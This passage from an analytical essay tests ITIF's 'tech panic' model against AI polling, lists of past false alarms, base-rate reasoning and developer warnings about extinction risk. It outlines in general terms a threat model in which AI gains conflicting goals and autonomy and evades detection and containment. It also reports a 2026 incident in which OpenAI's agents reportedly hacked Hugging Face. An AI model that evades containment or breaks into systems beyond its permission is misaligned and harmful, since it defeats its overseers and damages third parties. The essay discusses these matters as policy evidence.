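None of these series shows the lasting decline that the model predicts. Pew's figure jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed within two points of that level since. Gallup's and YouGov's figures fell for a while as AI use grew, which is the best evidence for ITIF's model in the polls. But Gallup's figure returned almost to its earlier level within a year. Worry about jobs has also risen. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71% between 2024 and 2026 in Pew's surveys, and from 73% to 79% in a single year in Gallup's.

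Part of the rise in the share of Quinnipiac respondents expecting more harm than good from AI came from people forming an opinion. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points.

Young adults are the biggest problem for the idea that familiarity calms people. In Pew's series, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, and it kept rising after older people's concern had levelled off. Gallup's figure for the same age group rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. According to Pew, most people in this group use chatbots, so it's hard to attribute their concern to inexperience. Knowledge doesn't seem to calm people either. The share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% over the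 two years in which, according to Gallup, attitudes stopped improving and then worsened. In the late-2024 YouGov survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI feared that it would end humanity, compared with 36% of all respondents. This doesn't show that knowledge causes fear, since people who are already worried may read more about AI, but under the model, one would expect the opposite pattern.

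Politics seems to matter too. Since 2023, concern about extinction has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but has hardly changed from 45% among conservatives. Nothing in the model would explain this split. In 2017, Hagemann based his argument on agreement between the parties.

A defender of ITIF could fairly object that concern isn't the same as panic. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still expect to lose her job to it. In September 2026 Quinnipiac found that 47% of Americans wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. People can hold these views without panicking. But without an agreed measure of panic, these polls are the nearest thing to a test.

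In an older study of press coverage, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to rate each paragraph for optimism and mark particular hopes and fears. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years, and coverage of both kinds grew rapidly after 2009. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled compared with the 1980s. This finding rests on only 231 mentions, and a mention counted if just one rater marked it, but Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015 showed a similar rise.

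This fits the rising half of ITIF's curve, but fits less well with the idea that frightening stories take over the news, because most coverage stayed hopeful even as one fear grew. The series ends before ChatGPT, and the balance of coverage may have changed since.

### A peak without a date

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, wrote in Techdirt's *2024*, a review of the year, that AI panic "reached a peak and then fell down" that year. She said it had arrived at the point of practicality, which in ITIF's model is when people stop believing the warnings. Her evidence was mostly about officials. Gabriele Mazzini, the EU AI Act's lead author, had said that the law's regulatory bar might be too high. California's governor had vetoed SB-1047, a safety bill with strict liability for developers. The incoming Trump administration seemed less interested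 in talk of doom.

She had a better case than this evidence suggests, because the YouGov and Gallup figures were also falling around that time. But Pew's figures hardly moved, and 36% of Americans were still worried about human extinction at the end of 2024, so it's hard to say that people had stopped believing the warnings. The decline didn't last either, as YouGov found later in 2025 that concern about extinction had risen since March.

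By September 2026 the alarm was back in the news. Barrett describes neighbours in suburban New Jersey who had been reading about the July hack and asked their congresswoman about self-improving machines taking over the world. Anthropic had just published a report on criminals and state-backed groups using its models to design bombs and pathogens, and a former employee had said the company's products could destroy humankind by 2030. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. At the end of the month Quinnipiac reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

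These events probably don't explain the trend in the polls. Pew finished its 2026 survey in June, before the hack, and Quinnipiac's measure of harm in daily life was slightly lower in September than in March.

The people raising the alarm now include the people selling AI, which is also awkward for the model. Grady and Castro blamed elites, threatened industries, professional critics and the news media. Barrett, who wants stricter regulation, thinks the executives talk about the apocalypse to distract from their reluctance to regulate themselves. He also cites the columnist Brian Merchant, who calls this doom marketing because a product that sounds all-powerful attracts investors and customers. These motives, like those on ITIF's list, don't settle whether a warning is true.

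This evidence does little to confirm or refute the model, because Grady and Castro never said when the peak would come or how high it would be. If concern stays high, that can be read as the panic still rising. If it falls, fears are deflating, and if it rises again afterwards, that can be one of the "micropanics" that the model allows for in the third stage. Weiss-Blatt's peak in 2024 and the alarm of 2026 could be a peak and a micropanic, two points on a rise with a small dip between them, or parts of two separate cycles, one about chatbots and one about agents. The model permits all three readings, and it's hard to think of a poll result that would rule the model out.

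The best defence of the model is that the panics in ITIF's histories lasted for decades, whereas ChatGPT has been available for four years. Grady and Castro date the point of panic over books to around 1817, when Samuel Taylor Coleridge complained about how many there were, and their clippings from the height of hysteria date from 1863 to 1897. The alarm over recorded sound lasted from the 1900s to the 1940s. Half of American adults still don't use a chatbot, so the public may not have reached the stage of embracing the technology. AI also keeps changing, and somebody who got comfortable with a chatbot in 2023 has had little time to get used to autonomous agents.

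This answer is reasonable, and nothing in the polls refutes it, but it makes the model much less useful. If the decline may take 80 years to arrive, a legislator can learn almost nothing from the curve about the next five, and waiting for the final stage before passing any law could take decades. People who applied the model to AI also didn't seem to have decades in mind. Hagemann thought in 2017 that the turn was imminent, and ITIF thought in 2023 that the peak was near. The answer also doesn't easily explain why young adults have grown more worried even though they have taken up chatbots.

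Defenders could fix the problem by predicting a change by a set date, for example that the share of daily chatbot users who are more concerned than excited will fall below some figure by 2030. ITIF's 2016 prediction about a repeat of Pew's privacy survey came close to this.

### The panic label in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 several commentators were using the language of panic without the model's stages. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that there were better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, compared fear of AI extinction to panic over Covid. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* accepts that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics argue in a level-headed way. It reserves the word "technopanic" for people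 who use scare tactics to win extreme measures.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, used the word more broadly. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, wrote that calls for a permanent ban on "superintelligence" were inevitable, because people across the political spectrum dislike the risk and disruption of a dynamic market economy. Two weeks later, Pethokoukis (2026), in *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’*, wrote that AI doomers had borrowed their script from Frank Herbert's science fiction, and recommended Isaac Asimov's story of patience through crisis instead. Unlike Hagemann, he explained the fear by temperament and reading habits, which doesn't depend on whether the fear ever peaks or fades.

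## Do past false alarms count against warnings about AI?

Past panics matter to AI policy only if they are evidence about AI. ITIF's writers think they are, and across several reports and articles they have made an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. People have greeted many new technologies with warnings of disaster, and most of the disasters did not happen.
2. The warnings about AI resemble the earlier ones. They mostly describe harms that have not happened yet, and they spread because frightening claims attract attention and money.
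3. Nobody has produced direct evidence strong enough to make AI an exception.
4. So the worst warnings about AI are probably wrong too, and governments should not restrict the technology because of them.

In this form, the argument is that past false alarms justify a low starting estimate of the danger from AI, and that anyone who wants a higher one should give evidence about AI itself. This is a weaker claim than saying that AI is safe because novels were. Grady and Castro add that people who warn about a technology nearly always think their own case is the exception, often because they have forgotten the earlier scares. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, contrasted social media with the bicycle, which he said nobody had got upset about, although newspapers had accused bicycles of driving people insane.

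Some of the old fears faded because people reduced the danger or got used to it, so there were fewer false alarms than ITIF suggests. But its argument could still hold with fewer examples.

### The collider and the 10% estimate

In December 2023 the US Senate held a forum on AI and "doomsday scenarios". In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, ITIF policy analyst Hodan Omaar compared talk of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She noted that physicists had encouraged the fear. Two of them wrote in 2001 that such colliders would be "black hole factories" if space had extra dimensions. The collider made no dangerous black hole, and Omaar said halting the research would have been misguided.

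The fear that a particle collider would destroy the Earth is a better comparison than the phonograph, because the feared harm was the end of the world and experts took part in the discussion. Physicists answered the fear by pointing out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it, not by citing earlier scares. Nobody can offer the same reassurance about AI, because no natural process has already tested the danger in the same way.

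Omaar also conceded that the absence of catastrophe doesn't make oversight unnecessary, and that policymakers have to deal with the possible risks because they can't tell which experts are right. She suggested an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would develop tests for artificial general intelligence and prepare a plan in case anyone built it.

In September 2026, Castro disputed a more specific warning from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, Castro replied that there is "no empirical basis" for such a number. He argued that no AI system has ever tried to exterminate humanity, so nobody can calculate how often that happens, and that there is no model for converting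 today's capabilities into a probability of extinction. For extinction to occur, he wrote, an AI system would have to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, and gain enough autonomy and resources to act on them. People would have to fail to detect or contain it, and it would then have to overcome any remaining obstacles. Castro acknowledged that researchers had demonstrated parts of this sequence in controlled settings, but he saw little evidence that the whole sequence would occur.

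The complaint about missing data is fair, but it applies to low estimates as well as high ones. If nobody can calculate the risk because nothing like it has happened, nobody can calculate it from the history of cameras and cheap novels either. The objection about the chain of assumptions is stronger, but a long chain doesn't guarantee a tiny probability. The probability depends on how likely each step is, so settling the matter means arguing about the steps. Five steps that are each 63% likely, given the ones before, have a combined probability of about 10%, while for five that are each 10% likely it is one in 100,000.

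Castro also argued that more capable AI may help safety. It could be better at recognising dangerous actions and following constraints, and could help researchers find security holes or study how other models work. Slowing AI down might therefore slow the defences too. He concluded only that the evidence doesn't establish that more capable AI is inevitably harder to control. That is true, but a 10% estimate doesn't require it to be inevitable. Like Omaar, he favours a lot of work on the problem, including tests for dangerous capabilities, better containment and alignment research, because "potentially catastrophic risks justify research precisely because uncertainty remains".

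### Which technologies belong on the list

ITIF's histories cover three media technologies and three that threatened privacy. Few people feared that the phonograph, for example, would kill large numbers of people. ITIF also chose its cases to illustrate a curve on which fear eventually fades, so it was unlikely to include technologies that people rightly continued to fear. It includes neither asbestos nor leaded petrol. The Roots of Progress, a blog that celebrates technological progress, reports that people used early X-ray machines without shielding and that many technicians had to have hands amputated. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes hazards, including leaded petrol and mercury, that authorities failed to act on in time despite early warnings.

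Leaving out even a couple of such cases can matter a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone lists 20 feared technologies that all proved harmless and asks how likely the next one is to be dangerous. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such estimates, adds one imaginary dangerous case and one imaginary harmless case before taking the proportion, so that a clean record never produces an estimate of zero. The result is (0 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 1/22, which is about 4.5%. If the list left out two technologies that proved dangerous, the corrected estimate would be (2 + 1)/(22 + 2), or 3/24, which is 12.5%, nearly three times as high. The rule also assumes that the next technology resembles those on the list, and people dispute whether AI does.

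Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the same 2013 volume, tried to find out how often regulators had acted against a nonexistent danger. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm or over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the danger did not exist. Four cases met this test: the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and a response to a maize disease that did not return as feared. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, including mobile phones, they thought the evidence was still unsettled.

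Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms in 88 cases can't tell us how often warnings in general are false. Their definition excludes every scare that regulators ignored, so it leaves out the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no such link, and by any ordinary standard the scare was a harmful false alarm. The 88 cases also came mostly from a few works by writers who were looking for false alarms, so they aren't a sample of all warnings. Hansen and Tickner, who favour precaution, admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their count is mainly a reason to check a list of supposed false alarms before relying on it.

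Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a fairer sample of 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had collected. With a generation of hindsight, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in *Resources*. His cases included asbestos, thalidomide, DDT and the flavouring MSG (RFF, *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*, 2004). That rate doesn't transfer to AI any better than ITIF's does, since Mazur's cases were about health hazards such as drugs and pollutants, but it shows how much the share of valid warnings depends on who chooses the cases.

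Defenders can reply that AI is more like a printing press than like asbestos. Grady and Castro argue that books, recorded sound, films and generative AI all have many uses, brought the public new kinds of content, and made content much cheaper to produce. These similarities are good grounds for comparison if the worry is about trashy writing or musicians' wages, but they have little bearing on whether an AI system could break into a power station or escape its developers' control.

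Malo Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, told the forum where Omaar appeared that general AI really is different. Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky set up. He argued that developers don't understand why these systems act as they do, because they "grow" them through training instead of designing them piece by piece. He added that once machines can do a task such as playing chess, they quickly become better at it than people. He then went much further, calling human extinction the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. Even readers who doubt that conclusion can accept that he identified specific differences that people can investigate. Grady and Castro's answer, that alarmists always say "this time is different", doesn't address any of them.

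### What a list of failed warnings can prove

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, finds this kind of argument baffling. In an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he discusses a social media thread that used old fears about coffee to argue that AI is safe, and he calls the imagined disaster a "coffeepocalypse". He usually replies that people have also worried about things that did happen. But because clever people keep making the argument, he tries to work out what they might mean.

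People who cite past false alarms might mean that technologies rarely go wrong, but that wouldn't explain why they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. They might mean that prophecies of mass death always fail, but the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS all killed enormous numbers of people. If they only want to show that a fear can be mistaken, hardly anybody disagrees. Or they may want to remind the listener of all the panics that came to nothing. Alexander answers with a list of dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. The failed panics would support a rule of thumb only if people panicked needlessly more often than they underestimated real dangers, and he doubts that anyone has shown this.

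Alexander also caught himself accepting the same kind of argument from his own side. Stuart Russell has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had liked this story as a warning against calling superintelligence impossible. But one failed dismissal is no better as evidence than one failed alarm. Such stories may unsettle somebody who is completely certain, but they don't help much in estimating how dangerous AI is.

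His most useful suggestion is that anyone who looks for failed warnings will find a few, so a listener learns almost nothing from hearing about them. A warning drawn at random from all past warnings would be slightly stronger evidence.

Grady and Castro offer more than a single anecdote, and the motives they list could explain why people raise alarms about new technologies regardless of the facts. But if people raise alarms about harmless and dangerous technologies alike, an alarm is very weak evidence of whether a technology is dangerous.

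Suppose, in another example with invented numbers, that one technology in ten is dangerous, and that 90% of dangerous technologies and 80% of harmless ones cause an outcry. Out of 1,000 technologies, 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 720 of the 900 harmless ones would cause an outcry. About 11% of those 810 outcries would be about something dangerous, so hearing one should raise the estimated chance of danger from 10% to about 11%. An outcry would be reassuring only if harmless technologies were more likely to cause one than dangerous technologies were. Mazur's cases give no sign of that. According to Resources, he found that warnings hyped by sources or journalists were "no more or less likely to be valid" than the rest.

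### When the developers give the warning

Mazur did find that warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a citizens' group. The people raising the alarm in ITIF's histories are mostly critics, clergymen, politicians and rival trades, but some of those warning about AI build it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that the warnings of September 2026 began with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Constantin adds that Hinton told the BBC it was "not unreasonable" to put the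 risk of human extinction from AI over the next ten years at one in ten.

These people know the technology, but they are giving personal estimates, not research findings of the kind Mazur had in mind.

In ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), David Moschella admitted that he first thought the signatories of the extinction statement must see something he didn't. He then followed their public explanations and heard only familiar worries, such as student plagiarism and deepfakes. He was also confident that machines surpassing humans in general intelligence "won't happen for a very long time, if ever", which was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now. ITIF's president, Atkinson, wrote to the Senate that it was as if "a collective panic" had swept many of the experts. *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, compares fears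 of AI-designed bioweapons to the fear of witches, which many elites and experts endorsed in the seventeenth century. Eminent people can share a delusion, but AI researchers, unlike the judges in witch trials, can run experiments on the thing they fear.

In his September article for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro said that the experts' views deserve consideration but are hardly new, since Musk was already talking about "summoning the demon" in 2014. A warning's age counts against it only if it gave a date that has passed. Grady and Castro's better example is Yudkowsky, who they say once predicted superhuman machine intelligence by 2021.

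A more damaging charge is that the developers gain from the alarm. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that the panic over AI reverses the usual moral panic. In Stanley Cohen's account, politicians, experts and the press condemn a marginal group. With AI, the chief executives, leading scientists and investors of the big laboratories are warning about their own product. Like Merchant, Luccioni and LaCroix regard this talk of doom as marketing, and they add that expensive licensing rules could keep smaller competitors out. Meanwhile, they say, the public gives less attention to pollution from data centres, the taking of other people's work as training data, and other existing harms.

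This is a good reason to be wary of chief executives who predict doom, but it explains less about Coxon, who gave up his job. The companies also face what Bourgon, speaking to the senators, called a "nigh-insurmountable financial incentive" to develop more capable models. A warning requires little sacrifice if the company carries on as before, so it makes sense to look at what the person giving it is prepared to give up. Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown is a mixed case. He wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve, but McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, judged that none of his three proposed steps would slow progress much on its own. Funding doesn't separate the two camps neatly either, since Anthropic is on ITIF's list of supporters.

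### Harm that nobody can undo

Waiting for a panic to pass makes sense when a legislature can repair the damage later. Congress gave composers a royalty when recorded music was already selling, and the law could still help them. If AI killed everyone, no later law could repair the harm. People can also only look back on technologies that humanity survived, so that record of survival is weaker evidence than it seems that humanity will survive AI.

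On its own, though, the argument from irreversible harm would justify too much. Castro cites "grey goo", the idea that self-replicating nanomachines might consume the world. If only the size of the harm counted, that story would have justified a ban on nanotechnology. Alexander similarly argues on Astral Codex Ten that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm eventually leads to strange conclusions, and that nobody has a good theory of when this starts to happen. So people who want to act early still need some evidence that the danger is more than speculation.

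ITIF's main answer is that premature rules do harm of their own. Castro and McLaughlin (2019), in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a "better safe than sorry" approach would discourage people from adopting AI and hold back economic growth and social progress. They preferred an "innovation principle", which assumes that most innovations are beneficial and carry little risk, and deals with specific problems if they occur. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) adds that a ban would halt scientific progress and weaken national security. President Trump gave a similar reason in September 2026, saying he was concerned about losing to China, not about extinction. Moschella argued that governments that tried to anticipate every problem "would just be guessing".

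Acting on a false alarm can do real harm, some of it irreversible. If slowing AI down delayed a medical treatment, some patients would die waiting for it. Acting on a false alarm can also kill people directly. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu and reached 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision wasn't obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people a real epidemic could have killed.

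Moschella's case for patience also depends on AI's risks building up slowly, as those of climate change do, so that society can respond gradually. Hubinger and Coxon expect AI's risks to build up faster than that. Climate change is also an awkward example to use in an argument for patience, since Alexander lists it among the dangers that people ignored until they were already out of hand.

The two sides are closer on practical measures than the word "panic" suggests. In 2025 ITIF recommended incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. Amodei wants AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. A government could require all three without waiting for public fear to subside or deciding whether AI development should slow down.

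It also wouldn't have to act on speculation alone, because some harm has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Luccioni and LaCroix see this as a security failure by OpenAI that talk of "rogue" AI helped to excuse. Whoever was to blame, the break-in happened outside a controlled setting and was a realised harm by ITIF's own test. Luccioni and LaCroix also report that employers cited AI when they cut more than 100,000 American jobs in 2026. Those losses are realised harm too, although an employer's explanation is weak evidence that AI caused them. Neither case is anywhere near extinction, but under ITIF's 2015 rule, the break-in would be enough to justify requirements for how companies contain their agents.
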